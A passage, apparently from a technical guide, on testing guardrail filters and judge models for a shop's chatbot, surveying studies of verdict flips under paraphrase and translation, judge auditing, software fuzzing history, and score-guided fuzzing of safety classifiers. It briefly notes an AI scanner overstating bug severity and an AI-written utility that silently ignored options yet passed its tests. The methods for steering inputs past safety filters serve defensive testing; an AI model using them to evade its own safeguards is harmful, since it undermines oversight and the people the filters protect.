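Some filters also change their verdicts when nothing meaningful in the input has changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 filters that check an agent's next action before it runs. As a placebo, they added a trailing space to the user's request and collapsed any double spaces. One filter, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts. When they substituted different English words, it changed 13.4%. Subtracting the placebo rate gives an adjusted flip rate of only about 0.7 percentage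 points, which is the part due to the new wording.

After the adjustment, English rewording added at most 1.4 points for general-purpose models and 3.5 for ShieldAgent, a model trained specifically to judge agents. Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, against 1.6% for the placebo. Some individual cases were far above the averages. Translating one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish made another specialised filter block 92% of the agent's steps instead of 12%.

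Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change any verdicts under translation. It also gave the same verdicts on the original tests when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request. It apparently judged the agent's actions without using the request, so its consistency under translation does not measure how well it understands requests in other languages.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found much larger effects from rewording. They tested six open filters that give a model's reply a safety score from 0 to 1. A language model paraphrased each reply and then discarded any paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original. Fewer than 1% of replies flipped when the filter had scored the original as clearly safe, but 36% to 75% did when it had scored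 the original as clearly unsafe. Several of the figures for clearly unsafe replies are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that this group contained few replies.

These results differ partly because the studies count flips differently. For illustration, if each of ten paraphrases has an independent 2% chance of flipping, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of replies will flip at least once. Another difference is that Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text the filter was judging, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the user's request and left the agent's action unchanged. The shop's filter judges the customer's message, so Pinneri and Louizos's study is probably the better guide.

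Pinneri and Louizos also trained the filters to be more consistent. For each reply, they combined the scores *p*ᵢ of its *n* paraphrases into a target *p̂*, then adjusted the filter to reduce the average distance

(1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|.

Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target made verdicts more consistent, but partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark fell by about 1%. The alternative method sets the target according to how the scores are spread. The target is low (for example, the 25th percentile) when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and high (for example, the 75th) when a few look much less safe. Otherwise, it is slightly below the middle.

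This cut the average flip rate of each of the six filters, and accuracy rose for five of them. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, for example, had its flip rate fall from 44.5% to 24.7%. Results were mixed on styles absent from the filters' training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The larger Granite Guardian's flip rate on clearly safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Variants that no longer break the rule

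An inherited label is wrong if the change altered the meaning. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) asked people to check test cases from four tools that reword text automatically, and found that 44% were false alarms. One tool replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" in a film review but kept the negative label. Wang and colleagues cite this finding in *MTTM* as a reason not to rely on such tools for moderation tests.

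Better language models haven't eliminated false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Bad changes to the input were the most common cause of the false alarms. Rerunning a test doesn't expose these false alarms, since 46% of them recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

In the shop's case, a tool that swaps pronouns might turn "their order" into "my order". Passing the new message would be correct, but the test would record it as a miss. Suppose the shop generates 1,000 variants from forbidden seeds, and people check every one.

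| Variants | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still forbidden | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| No longer forbidden | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 variants, 150 passed the filter. But 200 of the 1,000 no longer violate the policy, including 60 of those that passed. The real miss rate is therefore (150 − 60)/(1,000 − 200) = 90/800, or 11.3%. The inherited labels would give 150/1,000, or 15%.

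Reviewing only the 150 passes would give a miss rate of 90/1,000, or 9%, which is too low because the total still includes 140 blocked messages that are no longer forbidden. Bad labels can also make a filter look better than it is. If only 10 of the 200 mislabeled messages had been among the passes, the real miss rate would have been 140/800, or 17.5%, rather than the uncorrected 15%. The 140 wrongly blocked messages are also useful as examples of false blocks on messages that closely resemble forbidden ones.

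The *AEON* tool helps find bad variants. It compares the few words around each change as well as the whole sentence, because one new word hardly affects the similarity of two long sentences. It also scores how natural the variant sounds. Its average precision at spotting changes of meaning was 0.69 out of 1, which is good enough for deciding which variants people should read first, but not for deleting variants unread.

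### Auditing a judge model

The shop will probably want a judge model to decide which of 100,000 variants still break the policy. It should first have people label a random sample, then compare their labels with the judge's to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of forbidden messages that the judge calls forbidden, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of permitted messages that it calls permitted.

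A judge can agree with most human labels and still miss every risky case. In a small pilot described in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with the author on 72% of safety-risk labels but found none of the 11 risky cases. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed on 80%.

The audit in *SARSteer* (2025) is a more typical example. People labelled 500 replies from AI models that process audio. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe replies (98.4% sensitivity) but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (86.3% specificity). All 43 were refusals followed by harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. The judge agreed with the human labels 91% of the time, but it counted 226 unsafe replies instead of 186.

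Knowing both error rates makes it possible to correct the judge's count. If θ is the true share of forbidden messages, the share that the judge calls forbidden is

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 (all figures in this example are illustrative). It would label as forbidden 93 of the 150 passed variants and 667 of the 850 blocked ones, which gives a miss rate of 93/760, or 12.2%. For the passed variants, *p* is 93/150 = 0.62, so θ is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.6, or 90 messages. The same calculation gives 710 messages for the blocked variants, so the corrected miss rate is 90/800, or 11.3% again.

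This works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, which may well not be true. Messages that got past the filter are likely to be harder for the judge too. If the judge correctly labels only 70% of the forbidden messages among the passes, it will label 75 of the 150 passes as forbidden, and the formula will estimate 64 forbidden messages instead of 90. The shop should therefore audit the passes and the blocks separately.

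Similar caution applies when testers move a judge to a new filter or a new kind of attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testers can reuse a judge's error rates only if they stay stable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed near chance when the inputs or models changed. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were also better at recognising violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. A polite question about an address seems closer to bad advice than to violence.

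More judge verdicts can't make up for a small audit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting a judge's score with no margin of error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates the uncertainty in the judge's verdicts from the uncertainty in the human labels, and having the judge label more messages reduces only the first. With 50 forbidden and 50 permitted messages in the audit, the 95% interval for the share of forbidden messages among the passes would run from about 50% to 70%, however many verdicts the judge gave. Halving that range would take four times as many human labels.

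With only 150 passes, people at the shop can read them all and leave the 850 blocked variants to the judge. The judge's mistakes matter much less on the blocked variants. Even if the corrected count of forbidden messages among them were off by 50, the miss rate would change by less than one percentage point.

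## How fuzzing works and what it found in parsers and web filters

Once the shop can tell whether a verdict is right, it can use a tool to generate test inputs. Programmers first built such tools for ordinary software, where the oracle is much simpler because a program should never crash or hang, whatever the input.

The idea for fuzzing came in the late 1980s, when a researcher was logged in to his workstation from home during a storm and noise on the phone line added stray characters to his commands. Programs that should have rejected the garbled text crashed instead. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up with fuzz, a program that produces streams of random characters. They fed its output to 88 standard utilities, such as text editors and document formatters, on seven versions of the Unix operating system. Depending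 on the version, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. One of the most common mistakes was a loop that kept storing characters after it had run out of space for them.

Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, so a utility that printed a wrong answer passed. Finding wrong answers requires another check, such as comparing the outputs of two programs that should agree.

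### The coverage-guided loop

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. The ten-line parser below reads a tag such as [60/3], meaning 60 euros for 3 items, and calculates the price per item.

```python
def unit_price(text):
    if not text.startswith("["):
        return "plain text"
    if not text.endswith("]"):
        return "unclosed tag"
    total, slash, count = text[1:-1].partition("/")
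    if not (total.isdecimal() and count.isdecimal()):
        return "not two numbers"
    items = int(count)
    return int(total) / items
```

The programmer forgot that the count could be zero, so the input [60/0] causes a crash on the last line. A random string will almost never have the right format to reach that line.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets there in stages, by keeping any input that reaches new code and building on it. AFL++ is a widely used tool of this kind, and AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes roughly this loop:

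1. Load the seeds into a queue.
2. Take the next input from the queue.
3. Trim it, as long as the program still behaves the same way.
4. Change it repeatedly to make variants, for example by flipping bits, inserting or deleting characters, or joining it to part of another input.
5. Run the program on each variant and record which branches of the code it takes. If a variant takes a new one, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
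6. Go back to step 2.

Here is how that might go for the toy parser, starting from a seed without brackets.

| Input | Change | How far it gets | What the fuzzer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/3 | None (seed) | Line 3, "plain text" | Puts it in the queue |
| 60/8 | Replaces the 3 | Line 3 again | Discards it |
| [60/3 | Adds an opening bracket | Line 5, "unclosed tag" | Keeps it |
| [60/3] | Adds a closing bracket | Line 10, a price | Keeps it |
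| [60/0] | Replaces the 3 | Line 10, crash | Reports it |

Suppose each of the three useful changes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any one try. A blind fuzzer always starts again from the original seed, so it needs all three in the same try, a one in a billion chance. The guided fuzzer saves its progress, so it needs about 1,000 tries for each change, or about 3,000 in all, plus the tries it uses on other inputs in the queue.

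AFL++ records branches by inserting a little code at each branch point when it compiles the program. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older description of the design, explains that the tool stores pairs of consecutive locations rather than single ones, so it distinguishes running block C then D from running D then C. It also stores roughly how often each pair occurred, in bands such as 4 to 7 or 32 to 127. It therefore counts a change from one loop iteration to two as new behaviour, but not a change from 47 to 48.

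The queue for a typical program grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, so the order in which AFL++ works on them matters. It favors inputs that are short and quick to run. It periodically picks a small set of these that together cover every pair seen so far, and it usually skips the rest until it has worked on every input in the set. It also abandons any variant that takes much longer than normal, because it could try many others in the same time.

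Guidance makes a large difference when the seeds are poor. AFL++ tested this on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files, with a dummy text file as the only seed. After a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing had reached 265 pairs of locations and guided fuzzing 2,597. In a separate experiment, which allowed only simple changes but began with a valid list of edits, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 pairs and guided fuzzing 2,040, so good seeds can evidently make up for some of the missing guidance.

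Guided fuzzing can be slow even on a tiny program. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* uses a function that checks four characters one after another and crashes if all four match. With 30,000 inputs each, a blind fuzzer got past one check and a guided fuzzer got past three, so neither caused the crash.

The older fuzzing method is still useful alongside the guided one. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran the original fuzz tools and the guided fuzzer AFL++ on ten Linux utilities, each in its standard version and in a version newly written by AI agents. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the standard versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. AFL++ found 10 crashes, and the original tools found 7 different ones. Three of those 7 were in a program that has no AFL++ results, so only four can be counted as crashes that AFL++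 missed. AFL++ may have missed these because each of its runs varied either the input data or the command-line options, while the original tools varied both together.

As in 1989, the crash oracle detects only bugs that cause a crash. The AI-written version of one utility, `less`, accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them, yet passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. A fuzzer would have missed the fault too, since ignoring an option doesn't cause a crash.

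### Generating inputs from a grammar

Most random changes to a structured file make it invalid. A parser for web pages requires tags to open and close in a sensible order. Many file formats also contain a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, which no longer matches if a single byte changes. The parser rejects such files at its first check, so the code after that check never runs.

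A grammar avoids this by describing what a valid input looks like. The one for the toy parser has three rules:

- A tag is "[", a number, "/", a number and "]".
- A number is a digit, or a digit followed by a number.
- A digit is any character from 0 to 9.

A generator starts with "tag" and keeps replacing each name with one of its definitions until only characters are left. Every result has the right format and reaches the parser's last line. If the generator is equally likely to pick either definition of a number, the chance that the count consists only of zeros is 1/20 + (1/20)² + (1/20)³ + … = 1/19. So about one generated tag in 19 crashes the parser, while the guided fuzzer takes thousands of tries to cause a crash.

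But someone has to write the grammar, and it only produces the kinds of input that person thought of. This grammar never produces an unclosed tag, so lines 3, 5 and 8 of the parser go untested. Testers can add inputs that deliberately break one rule. They can also combine the two methods, as The Fuzzing Book does, by using coverage to decide which grammar-generated inputs to develop further.

A dictionary, which is a list of the words and symbols a format uses, takes less work than a grammar. The fuzzer inserts these at random, and coverage shows which combinations get further into the program. According to AFL++, this is enough for the fuzzer to piece together statements in languages as complex as SQL, the standard database query language. For checksums, GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* recommends removing the check from the copy of the program under test.

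### Ten years of OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously, free of charge. After five months it covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the *OSS-Fuzz* project page. By August 2025, 1,320 projects were enrolled (*Raise or Check?*, 2026).

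AI models can now also find bugs at this scale by reading source code. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google's browser team fixed more security bugs in two AI-assisted releases than in the previous 23 combined. Kilian and Ingram argue that fuzzing is still needed, because AI scanners raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, so they have an interest in saying so, but a recent case partly supports them. An Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed only five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so most of the reports identified a real bug but overstated its severity.

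A fuzzer reports a crash together with the input that caused it, so anyone can run that input again. Somebody still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied when bugs turn up, using about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects with at least a year of history. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second did in 20%. The share first fell below 5% at the 26th session, then stayed around a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions.

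Bug discoveries peak early because the first sessions find bugs that were already in the code. The later bugs are probably newer on the whole. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research finding that recent code changes introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Their own data are consistent with this, since coverage changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug (up in 52%, down in 28%) but in only 39% of the sessions that found none. A fall in coverage often means that developers have added code that the fuzzer doesn't reach yet.

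Median coverage across all projects rises steadily as fuzzing sessions add up, but within individual projects the typical correlation between the number of sessions and coverage is 0.006, or practically none. The overall rise may partly reflect which projects have been enrolled long enough to appear in the later figures. In one project, the encryption library mbedtls, the correlation was −0.99 because the program grew while the fuzzer kept running about the same number of lines.

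### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that many Linux desktops use to open video and audio files, even though OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years. GitHub attributes the missed vulnerabilities to how the fuzzing was set up. A fuzzing tool needs a small program, called a fuzz target, to pass its inputs to a chosen part of the code. GStreamer had two fuzz targets, which together ran about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites, had 139, and fuzzing covered 93% of the code in the compression library bzip2.

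Poppler, which displays PDF files, looked much better, with 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage. But Poppler relies on other libraries, and many of these seem to have had no coverage recording, so the fuzzer got no guidance inside them. The OSS-Fuzz build also left out a library for the old DjVu format that came with Evince, the document viewer that uses Poppler. That library contained a flaw that let a malicious file take over the computer of anyone who opened it. The 60% figure was accurate only for the code that OSS-Fuzz measured, which didn't include everything users had installed with it.

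The third example, Exiv2, reads and writes the metadata in image files, such as where a photo was taken. Fuzzing found several vulnerabilities in it, but outside researchers were still reporting new ones more than three years after it enrolled. GitHub says this is because people who fuzz media software tend to concentrate on the code that reads files, since attackers supply those files, and neglect the code that writes them. But a website that makes thumbnails from its users' photos also runs the writing code on data from strangers.

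Some projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz fail to build and so get no fuzzing, while their developers may believe that Google is protecting them. The shop could also overestimate its coverage if its nightly job sent thousands of variants to the chat box and none through uploaded files or the order tool.

Writing more fuzz targets helps, and AI can now write them. SC Media reported that Google used a language model to produce new targets for 272 projects, which brought more than 370,000 additional lines of code under test and exposed 26 bugs. One of the bugs had been in OpenSSL for two decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. So even a project with very many fuzz targets can have code that none of them reaches.

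GitHub suggests aiming for more than 90% coverage, but even 100% can leave bugs behind. Its example is a function in a web server that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without trouble. The function divides by zero if one field in the request is exactly 4,312, and none of the runs used that value. The toy parser has the same problem, because [60/3] already reaches the last line and coverage then gives the fuzzer no reason to favor a zero over an 8. One remedy is to divide the possible values of an important variable into ranges and treat each new range as new coverage. Somebody has to choose the variables, because tracking all of them would overload the queue.

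Limits on input size and running time keep fuzzers from finding some bugs. One bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but fuzzers often limit inputs to about one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, but a fuzzer typically allows each input a few milliseconds.

### Message formatters

Forums and chat programs turn what people type into HTML, the language of web pages, so that a smiley becomes a picture and a web address becomes a link. They must do this without letting anyone insert code that would run in other readers' browsers, an attack called cross-site scripting. A formatter that fails at this returns a page that looks more or less normal instead of crashing, so the tester has to inspect the output.

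The security team PT SWARM looked for failures that occur when two parsers process the same text one after the other. For example, the first might turn a web address into a link, and the second might then find an email address inside that link and insert another link. Even if each parser is safe by itself, the combination can produce broken HTML that puts the user's text where the browser reads instructions.

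PT SWARM's *Fuzzing for XSS via nested parsers condition* describes a way to build test inputs from three lists. The first contains every kind of text that the program converts to HTML, such as links, smileys and bold type. The second contains the kinds that take an argument, such as the address in a link, and marks where other text could go. The tool puts each item from the first list into each marked place, and can add special characters from the third. If there were 50 kinds of text and 20 places, for example, the tool would generate 1,000 inputs before adding special characters. The method amounts to a very simple grammar that covers every pair of formatting features.

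The team found failures automatically by searching the output for an opening angle bracket inside an HTML attribute, where a correct formatter would never leave one. If an app hides its HTML, a tester can look for stray fragments of code on the screen.

The technique, which PT SWARM presented in 2021, exposed flaws in at least eight products, including the forum programs vBulletin and MyBB and the team chat program Rocket.Chat. PT SWARM doesn't say how many products it tested, so the failure rate is unknown. The result is still striking for so few inputs, and it came from knowing where two parsers interact. Coverage might not have guided a fuzzer to that interaction, since ordinary messages with one link and one email address already run both parsers.

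### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall does much the same job as a guardrail filter. It reads each request to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. One common attack is SQL injection, in which someone types commands for the site's database into a form. When the firewall wrongly passes a request, there is no crash or telltale bracket to reveal the mistake, so the tester needs another oracle and another way to guide the search.

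A grammar that describes only attacks can serve as the oracle, because the firewall should block everything generated from it and any input that gets through is a missed attack. Records of which attacks the firewall blocked can then guide the search for new ones. Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *A Machine-Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls*, generated SQL injection attacks from a grammar and recorded which ones the firewall blocked. They trained a classifier on those records to predict which attacks were likely to pass, and made new variants from the most promising ones. *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020) applies a guided search to firewalls that are trained classifiers.

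Both closely resemble the fuzzing loop but use a different rule for what to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that a firewall blocks anything that scores 0.8 or above, and a seed scores 0.97. If three variants score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.91, the search keeps the lowest-scoring one and continues from there, even though all three ran the same code. Many firewalls return only "pass" or "block", so the search has no score to lower. The classifier that Appelt and colleagues trained provides a substitute by estimating how close a blocked attack is to passing.

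As with the shop's messages, a change may make a variant harmless. A tester can check a SQL injection variant by running it against a scratch database, which is much more reliable than asking a person or a model whether a reworded message still breaks a policy.

The search also sends the firewall only inputs it should block, so it cannot detect false blocks. The share of variants that get through is not a miss rate for real traffic either, because the search keeps returning to whatever worked before. If 300 of the last 1,000 variants get through (again an illustrative figure), they may all be near copies that use the same gap, and correcting one rule could stop them all.

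## Fuzzing a guardrail filter

The shop can test its filter with the kind of search that testers use on web application firewalls. The search makes new variants from the ones that come closest to a wrong verdict. The tester has to decide which messages to start from, how to change them, what signal should guide the search and where to concentrate the testing effort.

### Testing the filter separately from the model

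Most published fuzzers for language models test whether the model itself refuses a request. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted software fuzzing to this task. Evaluating each attempt is slow because the model must write a full reply, which a classifier or judge then reads. Each attempt also provides little information if the model refuses almost everything, since nearly all attempts get the same result.

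*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these replies by reading the model's activations as it processes a request, before it starts to answer. A small classifier scores how closely the activations resemble those of harmful requests. The search needed one full reply per success, to confirm it, while LLM-Fuzzer needed between 180 and 304, depending on the model. The time per success fell by only about half, because scoring also takes computation. The method requires access to the model's internals.

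A separate filter is easier to fuzz because it returns a verdict without answering the request, and a classifier already produces a score. The shop should therefore send its variants directly to the filter. If it tested the filter and model together, the model might refuse a request that the filter had missed, and the miss would go unnoticed.

### Choosing seeds

The shop already has 1,100 labelled messages from its coverage table, half forbidden and half permitted. It should first run them all through the filter unchanged. Any wrong verdict is a failure found without fuzzing. The messages that the filter classifies correctly can serve as seeds, and the shop should pick enough of them to include every class in the table. If a variant of a seed then gets the wrong verdict, the change probably caused the error.

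The shop should include seeds with high, middling and low scores. A small change could tip a seed that scores close to the threshold, but a filter may also change its verdict on a confidently scored seed when it is reworded. Pinneri and Louizos found that 24% to 83% of replies with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 flipped under at least one paraphrase, depending on the filter. For two of the six filters, replies that had originally scored as clearly unsafe flipped even more often than these borderline ones.

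### Choosing how to change them

Different changes put different parts of the filter under strain, so the shop should use several classes.

| Class of change | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Character | A typing error in "address" | The normaliser |
| Word | "Parcel" instead of "order" | The pattern rules and the classifier |
| Sentence | The same request, asked indirectly | The classifier |
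| Language | Translation into Polish | The classifier's training in each language |
| Format | The request as a row in an uploaded table | The code that extracts text from files |
| Surrounding context | A long complaint about delivery before the request | The input limit and the handling of long texts |

Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, compared three ways of changing prompts on a separate injection filter, the Protect AI classifier. They had a language model write new attack prompts based on existing ones, then changed those prompts. They changed harmless prompts too, so that a filter retrained on the results would not learn to treat the change itself as a sign of an attack.

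The filter's accuracy was 95.9% before fuzzing. After one round, it was 67.4% on paraphrased prompts, 70.7% on prompts in a different format, and 73.2% on prompts with altered capitals, spacing and punctuation. Applying all three changes to each prompt gave 71.8%, so combining them lowered accuracy less than paraphrasing alone did.

These figures have two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues checked whether the attack prompts worked before fuzzing them, but not afterwards, so some variants may no longer have been attacks. The accuracy figures also seem to count both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless prompts. In the harshest test, where each round started from prompts that had already fooled the filter, accuracy fell to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues treat this as worse attack detection, but they also say that half the test prompts were harmless. A filter that missed every attack but passed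 every harmless prompt would still be 50% accurate on such a set. If the test set was balanced as described, the filter must also have blocked at least 36% of the harmless prompts.

The amount of surrounding context can matter as well as its presence. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts went from right to wrong with one added document, and 95% did with ten. The shop should try both short and long additions.

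Automatic checks can remove some bad variants before anyone reads them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* describes a tool with four such checks. One rates grammar. Another measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and rejects a variant if its perplexity is more than double the original's. Real customers make typing errors, and these checks might discard the variants that imitate those errors. The shop should therefore use the checks only on rewritten and translated messages, and people still have to check the meaning.

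### Choosing what the search follows

With a forbidden seed, the search tries to bring the score down below the threshold. With a permitted seed, it tries to push the score up to the threshold. Raw scores can hide progress near the ends of the scale, where a change from 0.9999 to 0.999 looks like nothing. Converting each score *s* to log-odds makes such changes visible:

ℓ(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

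With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.9999 is 7.8 units above it on this scale, and a score of 0.999 is 5.5 units above it. The search can therefore rank the second variant as closer to the threshold and continue from there.

Many commercial filters, like many firewalls, return only a verdict, not a score. Xu and colleagues compared two similar searches on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, both of which picked at random where to change the text. The search guided by a continuous score succeeded for 21% of the test requests, while the one guided only by whether each attempt had succeeded did so for 4%. The experiment tested the model's refusals, so the gap may be different for a filter.

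If the filter is a language model acting as judge, the shop may be able to recover a score from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFUZZ*, do this with their own judge by comparing the probabilities that it assigns to the words "Yes" and "No":

*s* = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)).

This works only if the filter's supplier makes those probabilities available.

A tester can also give partial credit to an input that gets through only some of the stages. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary requests, not attacks, to test whether AI agents follow written safety rules, such as asking the user before deleting a document. A run scored one third if the user's request entered the system, two thirds if the agent also took the restricted action, and the full point if there was also no request for confirmation on the way to that action. The shop could similarly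 give partial credit to a forbidden message that gets past the pattern rules but not the classifier.

### What replaces branch coverage

Keeping inputs that reach new code still works for the shop's normaliser and pattern rules, but not for the classifier. For the classifier, the search can instead keep variants that score closer to the threshold, which helps it find failures, or variants that differ from everything tried so far, which keeps it from finding the same failure repeatedly.

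Guardrail filters have no full substitute for the branch coverage and crashes that testers rely on when fuzzing ordinary programs. A tester can count a program's branches and report that 10% of them have never run, but nobody can count all the ways to ask for a stranger's address. A crash also comes with the line of code where it happened, which helps the programmer find the fault. When a classifier misses a message, there is no such line, so the tester has to infer the cause by comparing many failures.

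Counting activated neurons doesn't solve these problems. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven neuron coverage measures on several language models. They altered inputs that the models handled correctly to make two sets of copies, one that caused wrong answers and one that did not. Both sets activated new neurons, but the copies that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the others.

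The measures were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons, they correctly ranked a varied test suite above suites made of near copies. But using them to guide the search produced less than 5% more failures. The measures might help the shop notice that its seeds are too alike, if it can read the filter's activations, but they would hardly help it find misses.

### Spending the budget

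Trying every combination of changes is often too slow. *STELLAR* (2026) gives the example of eight features with five possible values each, which makes 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take more than 20 days. *STELLAR* instead uses an evolutionary search, which builds new tests from the most promising earlier ones. This search found more failures than random or combinatorial testing.

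Those five seconds include writing the test and waiting for a whole AI application to respond. A small classifier that takes 20 milliseconds per combination (an illustrative figure) could classify all 390,625 in just over two hours. For the shop, running the filter therefore takes little time compared with having a language model rewrite messages and, above all, having people check the results.

The shop also has to divide its queries among the classes of change without knowing in advance which will work. Li and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a standard method for this kind of problem. Each class *i* has two numbers, αᵢ and βᵢ, which both start at 1. Before each test, the tool draws a random value from the distribution Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ) for every class and uses the class with the highest value. It then gives the result a reward *r* between 0 and 1 and updates the class it used:

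αᵢ ← αᵢ + *r*, βᵢ ← βᵢ + (1 − *r*).

Suppose translation has earned a total reward of 4 in ten tries and typing errors have earned 1 in ten. Their distributions are then Beta(5, 7) and Beta(2, 10). If these were the only two classes, the tool would choose translation, which has worked better, about 93% of the time and keep testing typing errors the other 7%.

Li and colleagues found rule violations in 120 of the 402 agent add-ons they tested. The tool found about 35% fewer violations without this allocation method, about 29% fewer without partial credit for near misses, and about 53% fewer without the language model that rewrote requests.

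A search that is rewarded only for failures may use all its tests on one weakness. Li and colleagues therefore base 70% of the reward on closeness to a violation and 30% on novelty. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) keep an archive of earlier tests and reward new ones for being unlike them. Their method found fewer failures than a search for failures alone, but more types of failure in every case study. Finding more types is usually more useful to the shop, since near copies of a known failure add little.

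Repeating the same kind of change also brings diminishing returns. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, paraphrasing lowered the filter's accuracy to 67.4% in the first round and only to 66.2% after ten. The shop would probably learn more by trying new seeds or another kind of change.

### A filter that passed 98% of variants

Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken* (March 2026) describes a fuzzing experiment that included a separate content filter. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the security company where Chen and colleagues also work. The team started with four questions about making weapons, each built around a different keyword, and generated 100 variants of each question. A program applied up to 50 random edits to each variant. It chose from six operations, which could add stock phrases, line breaks or related words, repeat the keyword, or delete a word.

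The filter, which Unit 42 doesn't name, passed 97 to 99 of the 100 variants for each keyword. Three chat models received the same variants. One answered 1 to 4 of each hundred, another 20 to 75, and the third 5 to 90. Unit 42 concludes that this style of filter is "particularly brittle" when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion, because Unit 42 reports no results for the unmodified questions on the filter. If the filter would have passed those too, it has a serious gap, but rewording didn't cause it. The filter may have been designed for a different policy, or it may pass nearly everything. Running the four original questions and a few plain rewordings would have helped settle this.

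Unit 42 also doesn't report checking whether the variants kept their meaning. If all six operations are equally likely, 50 edits would on average add about 17 stock phrases and eight copies of the keyword, and delete about eight words. Some of the results might no longer contain a recognizable request, so a filter could be correct not to flag them.

An attempt on a chat model counted as successful only if the reply contained information about the weapon's ingredients, which suggests that the model still recognised the request. An attempt on the filter counted as successful whenever the filter classified the variant as harmless, even if the variant had lost its meaning. With one of the keywords, the three chat models gave 26 successful replies in total, so there is indirect evidence for at most 26 of its 100 variants that the meaning survived. Other variants may also have kept their meaning,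 since a model can recognise a request and refuse it, but the published results don't show how many.

Palo Alto Networks sells guardrails, and the article ends by recommending its products, so the company has an interest in showing that other filters fail. However, the lack of a baseline and of meaning checks would be a problem no matter who ran the test.

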